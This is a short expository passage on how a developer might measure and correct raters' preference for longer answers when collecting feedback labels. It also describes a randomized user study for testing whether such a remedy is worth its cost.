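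None of the remedies in the table deals well with length, which raters may value for good reasons in some answers and mistake for quality in others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists evaluations that control for length, along with separate labels for style. A developer could have raters compare a short and a long version of each answer that say the same things. If raters still prefer the long version, the developer has measured their bias toward length and can subtract it. But an explanation that helps one user may be padding to another, so someone still has to decide whether the longer version adds nothing.

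To find out whether a remedy is worth its cost, a developer could train one assistant on ordinary labels and another on labels collected with the remedy. If the usual raters compared the two on the usual screen, the first assistant would have an advantage, because its training rewarded whatever those raters respond to. It would be fairer to give each assistant to a random half of users and ask them, after they had acted on its advice, whether it had helped.
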